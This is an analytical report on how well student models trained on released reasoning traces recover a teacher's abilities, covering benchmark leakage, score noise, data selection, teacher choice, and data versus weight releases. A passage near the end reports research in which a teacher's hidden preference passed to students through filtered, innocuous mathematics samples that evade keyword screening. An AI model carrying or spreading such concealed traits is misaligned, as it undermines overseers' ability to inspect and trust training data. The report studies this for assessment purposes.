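The most familiar problem is leakage, where the training data contains a test problem or a close copy, so the student can answer from memory. OpenMathReasoning is at risk because Moshkov and colleagues collected their test problems from the same forums as their training problems. They removed close matches from the training set and limited the test to competitions from 2024 and 2025. Gao and colleagues pooled 11.4 million mathematics questions from open datasets, and 4.3 million remained after they removed duplicates and questions that shared runs of words with a list of benchmarks. They don't give separate counts for duplicates and benchmark matches, so the share of leaked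 questions is unknown. A search for shared wording also misses rephrased problems.

Leakage can lower the share of the gap recovered as well as raise it. If the test was in the base model's pre-training data, the base model's score goes up, and a student that ends at the same score appears to have learned less. If the test was in the teacher's training data, the teacher's lead looks too large. The usual protection is to use new tests. DeepSeek-R1 came out before the 2025 AIME took place in February 2025, so it cannot have been trained on that exam. The 253B Llama student recovered 91% of the gap on the 2024 exam and 86% on the 2025 one. Either a little leakage or a harder exam would produce that difference.

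Or it could be chance, because each exam has only 30 problems and one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 1.8 points between the 32B OpenMathReasoning student and DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 amount to about half a problem. If the problems were independent draws from some larger pool, a score *p* on *n* problems would have a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of DeepSeek-R1's score is almost 9 points on AIME 2025, where it scored 64.3%, and 1 point on the 975 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 10.5%. The student's 2.2-point shortfall on Humanity's Last Exam is therefore better evidence of a gap in ability than its shortfall on AIME.

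Converting scores into the gap recovered magnifies their error, because the formula divides by the teacher's lead. The 253B student's score of 66.4 on GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and DeepSeek-R1 led the original Llama by 28.1 points. An error of one standard error in the student's score alone would move the gap recovered from the 82% calculated above to 70% or 94%. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because all three models answered the same questions and an easier set would raise all their scores. It is still too large to rank two datasets by a difference of five percentage points.

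Averaging over repeated attempts reduces a different kind of error. A model samples its words at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a later Nvidia report, averages 64 attempts at every AIME problem. This gives a steady score for those 30 problems but doesn't measure how the model would do on another 30. Ahmad and colleagues also averaged 64 runs for their students, but they ran DeepSeek-R1 and the other comparison models only once, so the scores they wanted to match are noisier.

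Moshkov and colleagues entered a competition that allowed one submission a day, scored on 50 problems, and their results varied a great deal between submissions. Their 7B model matched or beat their winning 14B model on their own tests, but they could not get comparable scores with it in the competition. They suggest that their tests may have differed from the competition, or that small models fail on a few especially difficult problems, which is hidden by the average. Time limits may also have contributed, because their later models wrote about 10% more tokens per solution.

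Even the teacher's score is uncertain. *Llama-Nemotron* reports a score of 70.0 for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, while Moshkov and colleagues report 64.3. The 253B student scored 60.4, so it recovered 86% of the gap by the first figure and 94% by the second. All three scores should come from tests with the same setup and length limit.

Developers also adjust their training in response to tests. Nvidia chose among saved versions of its Llama students by their scores on some of the reasoning benchmarks. When early 8B students did badly in chemistry, a major part of GPQA-Diamond, Nvidia increased the share of chemistry samples. These choices raise scores on those tests more than they raise general ability. The 253B figure, however, could be too low. Nvidia had higher-scoring SFT versions but started RL from an earlier one because it led to a better final model. If the published row describes that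 earlier version, SFT could have recovered more of the gap.

A base model's score is becoming harder to interpret because developers now include material resembling post-training data in pre-training. The pre-training data of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* includes SFT-style samples for code, science and general tasks. Nvidia also generated new questions modelled on the training portions, but not the test portions, of many public datasets. Adding such questions to 100 billion tokens of further pre-training raised a trial model's GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9. If the teacher scores 71.5 and SFT takes either version of the trial model to 60, the gap recovered is 72% from the lower starting point and 61% from the higher one. The traces seem to contribute less in the second case only because similar data had already raised the model's score before SFT.

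### What the dataset's own subjects leave out

Publishers normally test a student on the subjects that the dataset covers, so losses elsewhere can go unnoticed. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. After SFT, the IFEval score of Nvidia's 8B student fell from 81.8 to 69.9, that of the 49B student from 92.1 to 81.9, and that of the 253B student from 89.2 to 83.2. *Llama-Nemotron* attributes the drop in the 49B model to SFT that focused on reasoning, and Nvidia used a separate round of RL to repair it.

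The gap recovered breaks down on this test. DeepSeek-R1 scores 88.8 on IFEval, slightly below the 405-billion-weight Llama, so the teacher has no lead to recover. For the 253B student the formula gives

$$\frac{83.2 - 89.2}{88.8 - 89.2} = \frac{-6.0}{-0.4} = 1{,}500\%$$

although the student got worse. The calculation makes sense only where the teacher is clearly ahead of the base model.

Gao and colleagues found larger side effects with a public mathematics dataset called MiroMind-M1-SFT. Training Qwen2.5-7B on it raised the model's average in mathematics from 39.8 to 71.0 but lowered its average in programming from 50.1 to 26.3. Training Qwen3-8B, a newer model, on the same data raised its programming average from 52.4 to 63.6. Side effects on one base model therefore don't reliably predict those on another.

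Narrow tests can miss gains too. Ahmad and colleagues trained one 32B student on their Python samples and another on the Python and C++ samples together. The two scored almost the same on LiveCodeBench, at 61.7 and 61.5. On problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, tested in C++, the student trained on both languages had a total score of 175.5, compared with 145.5 for the one trained only on Python.

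### Newer teachers

The Llama, OpenCodeReasoning and OpenMathReasoning scores date from spring 2025. They show how distillation from DeepSeek-R1 worked then, but are outdated as estimates of what somebody can get from Nvidia's data now.

The teacher alone makes a large difference. In *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of traces for the same 50,000 competition problems, one from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the other from GPT-OSS-120B. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-weight model, on 264,000 samples from each set, and on an equal mixture.

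| Source of the traces | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 71.0 | 59.4 | 49.3 |
| Half from each | 76.5 | 66.3 | 55.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.0 | 77.1 | 63.2 |

Every row uses the same number of samples, the same problems and the same base model, so the 17.7-point difference between the top and bottom rows on AIME 2025 comes from the traces. The experiment compares datasets and doesn't measure the gap recovered. The scores also don't show how much ability the data added, because Qwen3-30B-A3B could already write reasoning traces before this training.

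Du and colleagues also trained students with 8 billion and 30 billion weights to run Python code while reasoning. Both scored 100% on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when graded on their most common answer from 16 attempts. Scored this way, the exams can no longer measure how far these students are behind a teacher.

### Agent tasks

Nvidia's newer data is largely about agents. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents learn from a teacher in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher and trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to operate a command line. They adapted mathematics prompts from OpenMathReasoning, programming prompts from OpenCodeReasoning and software repair tasks, and had a language model invent tasks in nine areas, including security and data science. At each step the agent reads the terminal and replies with an analysis,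 a plan and the next commands. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's replies.

They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks written and checked by people. Each task comes with an isolated computer environment and a program that tests the result, and a model may have to compile software, configure a system or train another model. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) lists a score of 39.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on the same benchmark, which gives these results:

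| Base model | Before | After SFT | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 13.0 | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 20.2 | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.4 | 27.4 | 66% |

The size of the student matters much more on terminal tasks than it did on contest problems. The 7B OpenCodeReasoning student reached 78% of its teacher's LiveCodeBench score, while the 8B terminal student reached only 33% of its teacher's. The comparison is rough because the teachers, base models and tests all differ, but it fits the pattern of larger shortfalls on harder and broader tasks. An agent also has to get many steps right in a row, so a small weakness at each step can make the whole attempt fail.

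Pi and colleagues report an uncertainty of 2.4 points on the 32B student's score, which is equivalent to about 7 percentage points in the share of the gap recovered. They published most but not all of their synthetic data, so someone who trains on the public files might recover less of the gap than these figures suggest.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* reports scores of 19.9, 17.2 and 17.9 for Qwen3-32B trained on three different subsets of Nvidia's data, each with 15,000 samples. A subset with 3% of the samples therefore produced around 60% of the gain, and the choice of subset alone changed the score by up to 2.7 points. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) reports a rerun of Nvidia's finished 32B model that gave a different score from Nvidia's. It reports its own results without extending the time limit on tasks, a setting that can change an agent's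 score.

*Terminal-Universe* (2026) tests the same 32B model more broadly. The model scores 27.9 on a revised Terminal-Bench, about what Nvidia had reported on the earlier version. That success did not carry over to EvoCode-Bench v2, where the model scores 0.0 on one measure and 13.7 on the other. A second student built on Qwen3-32B, trained on a different group's data, also scores 0.0 on the first measure, so the limit may lie in the base model.

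Base models have meanwhile caught up with the teacher. The gains reported in *Terminal-Universe* imply that Qwen3.5-27B scored 41.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before that training, in a slightly different response format. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.6, so a dataset from it leaves no gap for such a model to close on this test. Training on the dataset may even make the model worse. In an experiment reported in *Tmax* (2026), SFT on a mix of agent data from Nvidia's terminal samples and several other groups substantially improved Qwen3-8B but made the newer Qwen3.5-9B worse. *Tmax* suggests that weak teachers are the likely reason, and gives DeepSeek-V3.2 as an example.

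## Finding which features of the data carry the ability

Assessors often have to judge a dataset before anyone has trained a model on it, and size alone is a poor guide. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, two equally large sets of traces for the same problems led to scores almost 18 points apart. Other features that might matter are the correctness of the answers, the difficulty and variety of the problems, the choice of teacher, and whether the samples contain traces.

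Researchers also disagree about what training on traces does. Some think the base model already learned the mathematics during pre-training, and that the traces only get it to work at length and check its steps. Others think traces teach the model something new, such as a technique for a certain kind of problem.

If traces bring out an ability the base model already has, a small sample should be enough and more should add little. The result should depend heavily on what the base model knows, and training in one subject should help in others, because checking one's steps is useful in any subject. If the model instead learns the ability from the traces, scores should keep rising as the data covers more kinds of problem, a weaker base model should be able to catch up with enough data, and the gains should appear mainly in the subjects covered and closely related ones.

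If traces mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, withholding 99% of a dataset achieves little, but the data also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If traces mostly teach new abilities, the size and content of the release matter a great deal.

### A thousand samples or several hundred thousand

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that post-training data brings out ability a model already has. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of mathematics problems, discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then discarded those that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 solved too often, which left 817. A student model trained on solutions to these problems scored 57.1% on AIME, while earlier SFT models trained on about a hundred times as much data had reached 6.5%. Ye and colleagues attribute this result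 to pre-training. By their figures, Llama 3 was pre-trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning, twice as many tokens as Llama 2 was pre-trained on in total.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, got a similar result with 1,000 samples. They had a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write traces for 59,029 questions, then selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. SFT on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024. Training on all 59,000 added little. Choosing 1,000 samples at random, or only for length or variety, gave results around 30% worse, so the small dataset's success depended on having a large one to select from.

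DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 samples instead of a thousand, scores higher on the same exam, at 72.6. The additional 799,000 samples seem to raise the score about as much as the first thousand did, although part of the difference may come from DeepSeek's stronger teacher.

Ahmad and colleagues found that programming scores did not level off as they enlarged OpenCodeReasoning in stages from 25,000 to 736,712 samples. LiveCodeBench scores rose substantially between 25,000 and 100,000 samples, where the added samples were only new solutions to the same 13,000 questions. The largest improvement came in the last stage, which added new questions. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a tiny dataset can get a model to reason, but they point out that the small-data studies mostly tested mathematics and conclude that the best programming scores need a lot of data.

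Two datasets of intermediate size help to reconcile these results. Both contain DeepSeek-R1's traces for a mixture of subjects. The company Bespoke Labs published the smaller one, and Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) expanded it in *OpenThoughts* to 114,000 samples, of which 20,000 are programming. The LiveCodeBench scores below come from Ahmad and colleagues, and the AIME scores from the other two groups. A dash means none of them gives a score.

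| Training data | Student | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench, all | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke Labs, 17,000 samples | 7B | 14.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| Bespoke Labs, 17,000 samples | 32B | 63.3 | 30.1 | 2.4 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 samples | 7B | 29.3 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 samples | 32B | – | 54.1 | 22.8 |
| OpenCodeReasoning, 736,712 samples | 7B | – | 51.3 | 18.0 |
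| OpenCodeReasoning, 736,712 samples | 32B | – | 61.8 | 31.5 |

With 17,000 samples, the 32B student did well on AIME and solved 80.6% of the easy contest problems, but almost none of the hard ones. The 7B student got far less from the same samples on both tests, but it gained more from further data. Moving from 114,000 samples to OpenCodeReasoning doubled its LiveCodeBench score, while the 32B student gained only 7.7 points.

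Both accounts can therefore be true of different parts of the ability. Nearly every trace contains the general habits of trying an approach, checking it and starting again, so even a small dataset has thousands of examples of them. A particular technique appears only in the samples whose problems require it. A large base model may have learned the technique in pre-training, in which case it has to learn only the habits from the traces. A small model, or any model working on the hardest problems, has to be trained on many examples of the technique in use.

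Gao and colleagues found the same limit when they trained smaller models on LIMO's 817 samples. Across nine mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 26.2 to 25.2 and Qwen3-8B's fell from 32.0 to 27.2. Training on their own 460,000 samples instead raised the averages to 64.1 and 68.8. Yet LIMO's samples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 50.2 to 66.8 and its programming average from 50.1 to 57.9. The samples are all mathematics problems, so it's hard to see how they could have taught it programming. The models trained on LIMO made only three passes over the data, which is a very short training run, and they might have done better with a longer one.

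A rise in the score, by itself, fits both accounts. One check is to give the base model more attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues let Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below their trained student. However, if a base model finds the right answer in only 3 of 64 attempts, that answer will usually lose the vote, even though the model already has the ability for training to bring out.

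For agent tasks, the evidence leans towards teaching. When Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to Qwen3-8B in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, the model's average on three agent benchmarks rose only from 2.7 to 3.6. RL can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes. SFT on a teacher's trajectories brought the average to 15.1, and RL then raised it to 21.7. The trajectories gave the model something it had lacked, though part of this may have been the format for operating a terminal.

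### Wrong answers to hard problems

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether training on correct samples helps a model more than training on incorrect ones. They used the part of OpenCodeReasoning that comes from CodeContests, because those problems have unit tests. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all of these samples, on those that passed the tests, and on an equal number that failed.

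| Training samples | Number | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.6 |
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.3 |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.5 |

The student trained only on incorrect solutions beat the one trained only on correct ones by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, but the two scored almost the same on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions belonged to harder questions, so keeping only correct solutions also removes many of the difficult problems. Because the two training sets differed in difficulty as well as correctness, the experiment doesn't show that errors help a student.

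A failed program can still come with a useful trace. The teacher may have identified the type of problem, ruled out slow methods and chosen a sensible algorithm before making a mistake in the code. SFT trains the student on all of that text, including the correct steps.

This suggests that removing the correct answers may not make a dataset safe. Taking every correct program out of this dataset would leave 294,367 samples, and training on about half that many failed programs gave a score within 1.8 points of training on the full set. Because the comparison doesn't include the base model's score, we can't tell what share of the gain survived. The result may also depend on the subject. A student model can learn how to break up a programming problem from an attempt that ends in a faulty program, but it can't learn the right temperature for a chemical process from a trace that gives the wrong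 one.

To isolate the effect of correctness, Gao and colleagues trained two students on the same 100,000 questions, one with checked traces and the other with unchecked ones. Checking raised the average score over four mathematics tests from 75.0 to 77.0. The gain was 3.8 points on olympiad problems and 0.1 on grade-school arithmetic. The effect of correctness is small compared with the effects of problem difficulty and the choice of teacher.

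Other experiments also show that filtering for correctness can hurt as much as it helps. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and kept half, chosen either at random or after a GPT model had checked them. The student averaged 64.8 in mathematics when trained on the random half and 61.4 when trained on the checked half. Muennighoff and colleagues got their result although their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 samples correct. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, a 2022 paper that predates the current reasoning models, reports that 28% of the samples with a right answer to a set of multiple-choice questions contained faulty reasoning. Removing these by hand made the student 5 to 11% worse than leaving them in, probably because it left fewer samples.

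### Difficulty, length and variety

Gao and colleagues compared six ways of picking 100,000 mathematics questions from a large pool. Picking questions that Qwen3-8B failed in all four attempts worked best, with an average score of 44.7 over four tests, compared with 37.2 for a random choice. Picking for variety gave 38.4, and picking by a scoring model's rating of complexity gave 39.2. The advantage of the best method was 18 points on AIME 2024 but zero on AIME 2025. For their final dataset, they also removed questions that a stronger model failed in all five attempts, since many of those are ambiguous or impossible. Guha and colleagues also gained 4 to 6 points over a random choice by keeping the questions that a language model rated as hardest or answered at greatest length.

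Moshkov and colleagues tested difficulty at a larger scale by adding a second round of training to their OpenMathReasoning models. They took only problems from the olympiad forums and dropped any that a 72-billion-weight mathematics model, with Python available, solved in more than 30% of attempts. They also dropped solutions shorter than 5,000 tokens. The student made four more passes over the remaining 2.2 million samples. On 256 recent competition problems, scored on the most common of 64 answers, the results for written reasoning were:

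| Student | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 7B | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| 14B | 62.9 | 65.2 |

When the students could run code, their scores hardly changed or fell slightly. The 32B student got somewhat worse, so Moshkov and colleagues kept its first-round version. The second round changed the difficulty, the length of the traces and the amount of training all at once, so the gains can't be credited to difficulty alone. The gains are also modest, since 3.1 points is eight problems out of 256.

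Raoof and colleagues found that, when training agents, dropping runs with fewer than five steps worked better than the two other filters they tried. The benefit remained when the students trained on the same total number of tokens, so it was not just an effect of more training. Longer runs probably contain more mistakes and recoveries for the student to learn from.

They also found that having the teacher attempt the same tasks more often stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 samples. They then took 997 questions about a cryptocurrency system called Tezos and had a model rewrite them into more than 21,000 versions, with no new underlying problems. When they added this set to the training data, scores kept rising up to 100,000 samples, by 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and by 7.7 on a set of software repair tasks.

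Adding variety can lower performance, because the new sources may have worse questions. At 100,000 samples, going from the best eight sources of tasks to the best sixteen lowered the software repair score from 49.0 to 40.3. Guha and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where two good sources beat sixteen. They also compared 27 sources of programming questions, with DeepSeek-R1 answering all of them. Questions from Nvidia's OpenCodeReasoning gave a programming average of 27.5, one of the highest, while the lowest-ranked source gave 7.0. Part of the Nvidia dataset's value therefore lies in its questions, which anyone can give to a different teacher.

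### The best model is not always the best teacher

Controlled comparisons suggest that the strength of the model that wrote a dataset, which publishers usually advertise, is a weak guide to how well a student trained on it will perform. Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B answer the same mathematics questions and trained a separate 7B student on 31,600 samples from each. QwQ-32B is the weaker model, 8 points behind on GPQA-Diamond and 23 behind on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Its student still averaged 71.6 in mathematics, compared with 64.8 for DeepSeek-R1's.

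Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, ran a much larger version of this experiment. They gave three teachers the same 1.89 million prompts and had each retry until an automatic check accepted its response, so the sets should not differ much in correctness. They then trained a copy of the Qwen2.5-32B base model on each set. The teachers' own scores come from Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *AM-Thinking-v1*.

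| Teacher | Teacher, AIME 2025 | Student, AIME 2025 | Teacher, LiveCodeBench | Student, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 70.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.5 | 62.2 | 70.7 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 52.8 | 64.3 | 57.0 |

Qwen3-235B-A22B leads AM-Thinking-v1 by 7 points on AIME 2025, but the student trained on its output scores 10 points lower than the student trained on AM-Thinking-v1's. This result calls for some caution because the same team built AM-Thinking-v1 and ran the comparison. A more interesting reason for caution is that AM-Thinking-v1 itself started from Qwen2.5-32B, so the better student learned from a closely related model.

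That may explain much of the result, because SFT changes the student most where a sample differs from what the student would have written, and a related model's traces differ less. Tian and colleagues measured this indirectly with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for text that a model can predict more easily. They scored the traces with another 32B model and got perplexities of 2.5 for AM-Thinking-v1, 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.0 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. Trace length doesn't explain the result, since the AM-Thinking-v1 and DeepSeek-R1 traces have almost the same average length.

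Kinship can't be the only factor, however. GPT-OSS-120B is unrelated to the Qwen models, yet it was a much better teacher for a Qwen student than DeepSeek-R1-0528 in the experiment by Du and colleagues. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the GPT-OSS models' traces as concise and DeepSeek-R1's as more detailed. So a teacher that writes longer traces is not necessarily better, even though keeping a given teacher's longer traces can help.

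The mismatch is greatest for agents. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers on the same tasks, and the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the weakest student. That student scored 3.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, while one trained on runs by GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model, scored 8.6. OpenAI doesn't show its models' full reasoning, so the GPT-5.3-Codex runs may have given the student less reasoning to learn from.

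An assessor therefore can't judge how much capability a dataset will pass on by the strength of the model that wrote it. A short training run on the dataset, with the base model that people are most likely to use, is better evidence.

### Traces compared with answers alone

What traces add to answers matters to publishers because releasing only the answers is an obvious compromise. Gao and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between two datasets of about a million samples each, both used to train the same Qwen2.5-7B model. Nvidia's OpenMathInstruct-2 has ordinary worked solutions. For OpenThoughts3, Guha and colleagues took the mathematics questions from OpenMathInstruct-2 and had QwQ-32B write full traces.

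| Training data | Grade-school arithmetic | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 50.2 | 6.7 | 26.2 |
| Worked solutions | 91.6 | 65.9 | 6.7 | 26.8 |
| Full traces | 91.7 | 93.8 | 60.0 | 57.0 |

The traces made no difference on arithmetic, but on AIME the entire gain came from them or from something that accompanied them. OpenThoughts3 also has a newer teacher, a selection of harder questions, and some programming and science samples, but these seem unlikely to explain a 53-point difference.

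The benefit depends on the task. When Moshkov and colleagues condensed the traces used to train a model to choose among solutions, accuracy fell by only 1 to 2%. Even the short texts in these two cases contain some explanation, so data with only final answers would presumably transfer less.

Earlier research had made distillation look unpromising. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. The resulting models impressed human raters. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, but tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover well.

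Two things have changed since then. Base models now contain far more knowledge of mathematics and programming, the change that Ye and colleagues stress. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini also let users see their long traces, as Guha and colleagues note, so a student can copy the working as well as the finished answer. The comparison above suggests that better base models alone would not have been enough, because Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing on AIME from a million ordinary solutions. The warning from 2023 about evidence still applies. A student that sounds like its teacher may have learned only the teacher's style, so assessors need tests with checkable answers.

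### A checklist for a new dataset

These features make a large transfer more likely:

- full reasoning traces, or complete agent runs with the result of each step
- problems that the intended base model usually fails but a stronger model can solve
- many distinct problems from a few good sources, especially if the base model is small
- a teacher whose traces have already produced strong students from a similar base model
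- a base model that already knows the subject from pre-training, in which case even a thousand well-chosen samples may be enough

These make it less likely:

- short solutions without the working, if the worry is about difficult problems
- easy problems, including those left over after a strict filter for correct answers
- many attempts at the same few tasks
- a base model that already matches the teacher

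The share of wrong answers belongs on neither list until the assessor knows which problems they belong to.

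## Comparing a data release with a release of weights

The claim that publishing traces spreads almost as much capability as publishing weights rests on three premises:

1. A student trained on the traces scores nearly as high as its teacher.
2. The tests represent the teacher's abilities as a whole.
3. People who download the data can carry out the training.

The premise about the tests is the weakest.

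### Does the student come close to the teacher?

In contest mathematics and programming, training on released data often closes most of the gap between the student model and its teacher. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the 253B Llama student recovered 82–98% of its gap to DeepSeek-R1 on four tests. Recovery is lower for hard problems, small students and agent tasks. In one such case, an 8B student recovered only 28%.

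Part of the shortfall comes from how SFT works. In training, the student only continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own, and one mistake can lead it somewhere no trace covers. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes this as overfitting to the teacher's output, with poor results once the student's behaviour departs from it. Adding corrections of the student's mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the teacher writes those too, and the student can't reliably reproduce the teacher's way of reasoning.

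### Do the tests represent the teacher's abilities?

When a student nearly matches its teacher on tests from the subjects its training data covers, that is little evidence that it has the teacher's other abilities. *Llama-Nemotron* includes one test from outside the training subjects, JudgeBench, in which a model must tell a good response from a bad one. On it, the finished 49B student beat DeepSeek-R1 by about 6 points on knowledge questions but trailed it by about 4 on mathematics, 10 on programming and 15 on reasoning, a pattern that could not have been predicted from the student's AIME scores.

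Controlled changes to a task show the limit more directly. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on traces about how a program's result would change if one of its inputs had been different. The trained models did well on similar programs and fairly well on longer ones. The gains shrank when the test programs had more hidden variables or a different kind of loop, or when the question was a word problem. In most of these cases, the models did worse than before training.

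Training on traces seems to transfer method better than knowledge. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025), a student model with 1.5 billion weights surpassed its teacher on grade-school mathematics but improved little on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The paper attributes this to the many separate facts such a test requires. A trace that works through one problem contains few of them.

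Some abilities can even decline. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 reasoning models and finds that those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need no reasoning, while those trained with RL kept more of their ability. These are mostly finished public models that differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A student trained on released data can be broadly capable, but most of that breadth comes from its base model rather than the dataset. A copy of the teacher's weights has all of the teacher's abilities, including any that nobody has tested.

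### Can people do the training?

Many organisations can train a model on released data. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports training a 32B model on 100,000 public samples in about 20 hours on 16 H100 processors. Most individuals don't have that hardware or the skill to use it.

A dataset can spread an ability even to people who never train a model, because one group can train a student model on it and publish the weights for everyone else to download. Nvidia did this with its own OpenCodeReasoning dataset.

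Together, the premises support a narrower claim than the original, that publishing many good traces on a subject can spread much of the teacher's ability in that subject if somebody trains a suitable base model on them. The premises don't show that the teacher's other abilities spread too.

### The two releases, property by property

| Property | Teacher's weights | Dataset of traces |
|---|---|---|
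| First day | The model works as soon as someone loads it on large enough hardware | No new ability until someone has trained a model |
| What the user must add | Hardware to run the teacher | A base model, and computing power for training |
| Breadth | Everything the teacher can do | Mainly the subjects in the data and related ones |
| Ceiling | The teacher's level from the start, and higher with more training | Usually at or below the teacher's level with SFT alone |
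| Later base models | The model stays as it is, but can write new data for them | The same file can go into the training of each one |
| Mixing | Requires further training, or running several models together | Users can pick samples and combine them with others |
| Inspection | Anyone can test the model, but nobody can read its abilities off the numbers | Anyone can read the text, but its effects appear only after training |
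| Recall | Impossible once others have copies | Equally impossible, and students and derived datasets remain as well |

Weights also give more than the ability to run the teacher, because a running teacher can respond to the student's own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher rates every token of it. In simplified form, the rating that Nvidia used to train the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* is

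$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the problem and *y*_t is the token that the student chose. Suppose the student gave its token a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the rating is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the rating is about +0.6. A file of finished traces can't supply these numbers, because the student's answer isn't in it.

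This method can transfer abilities that the prompts never mention. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students generally got better at mathematics when a teacher rated the tokens in their answers to programming or science questions. Prompts about following instructions also worked. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the prompts. The publisher of a fixed dataset decides which of the teacher's abilities it demonstrates, whereas someone who holds the weights is much less restricted.

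Data is easier to take apart and recombine than weights. For *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers outside Nvidia drew 200,000 conversations from three of its Nemotron datasets: half general chat, a quarter multiple-choice science questions and a quarter software repairs. They removed the reasoning traces and trained their own models on the rest to give them ordinary abilities before an unrelated experiment. A publisher can't foresee such uses, and many of them, like this one, don't need the reasoning traces, which are the part of the data that causes concern.

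An assessor can search released data for dangerous subjects before anyone trains on it, which is an advantage for safety, but a search for words can miss something a student model will learn. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes teacher models that researchers had given a particular preference. The teachers wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and the researchers excluded every sample that named the preferred thing. Students trained on 1,000 of these solutions still shifted towards the preference, compared with students of a teacher that lacked it, while their mathematics scores stayed within one percentage point. When the samples were ordinary instructions and responses, the effect grew as the researchers increased their number from 1,000 to 4,000. These experiments tested preferences, not skills, so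 they don't show that a hazardous ability could pass through harmless text.

Withdrawing a dataset also leaves in place the copies people have already made, the student models trained on it, and the later datasets that include its questions.

### The ceiling, and how Nvidia's RL stage got past it

According to Nvidia's *Llama-Nemotron*, distillation inherently caps the student's performance, particularly when the base model is more capable than the teacher. Nvidia's evidence is its 253B model, which it trained with SFT and then RL. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same general claim in its review of earlier research.

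| Test | After SFT | Finished model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| MATH500 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Arena-Hard | – | 87.0 | 92.0 |

Arena-Hard measures how well a model's chat responses match human preferences, and the dash means that Nvidia gives no score for that stage.

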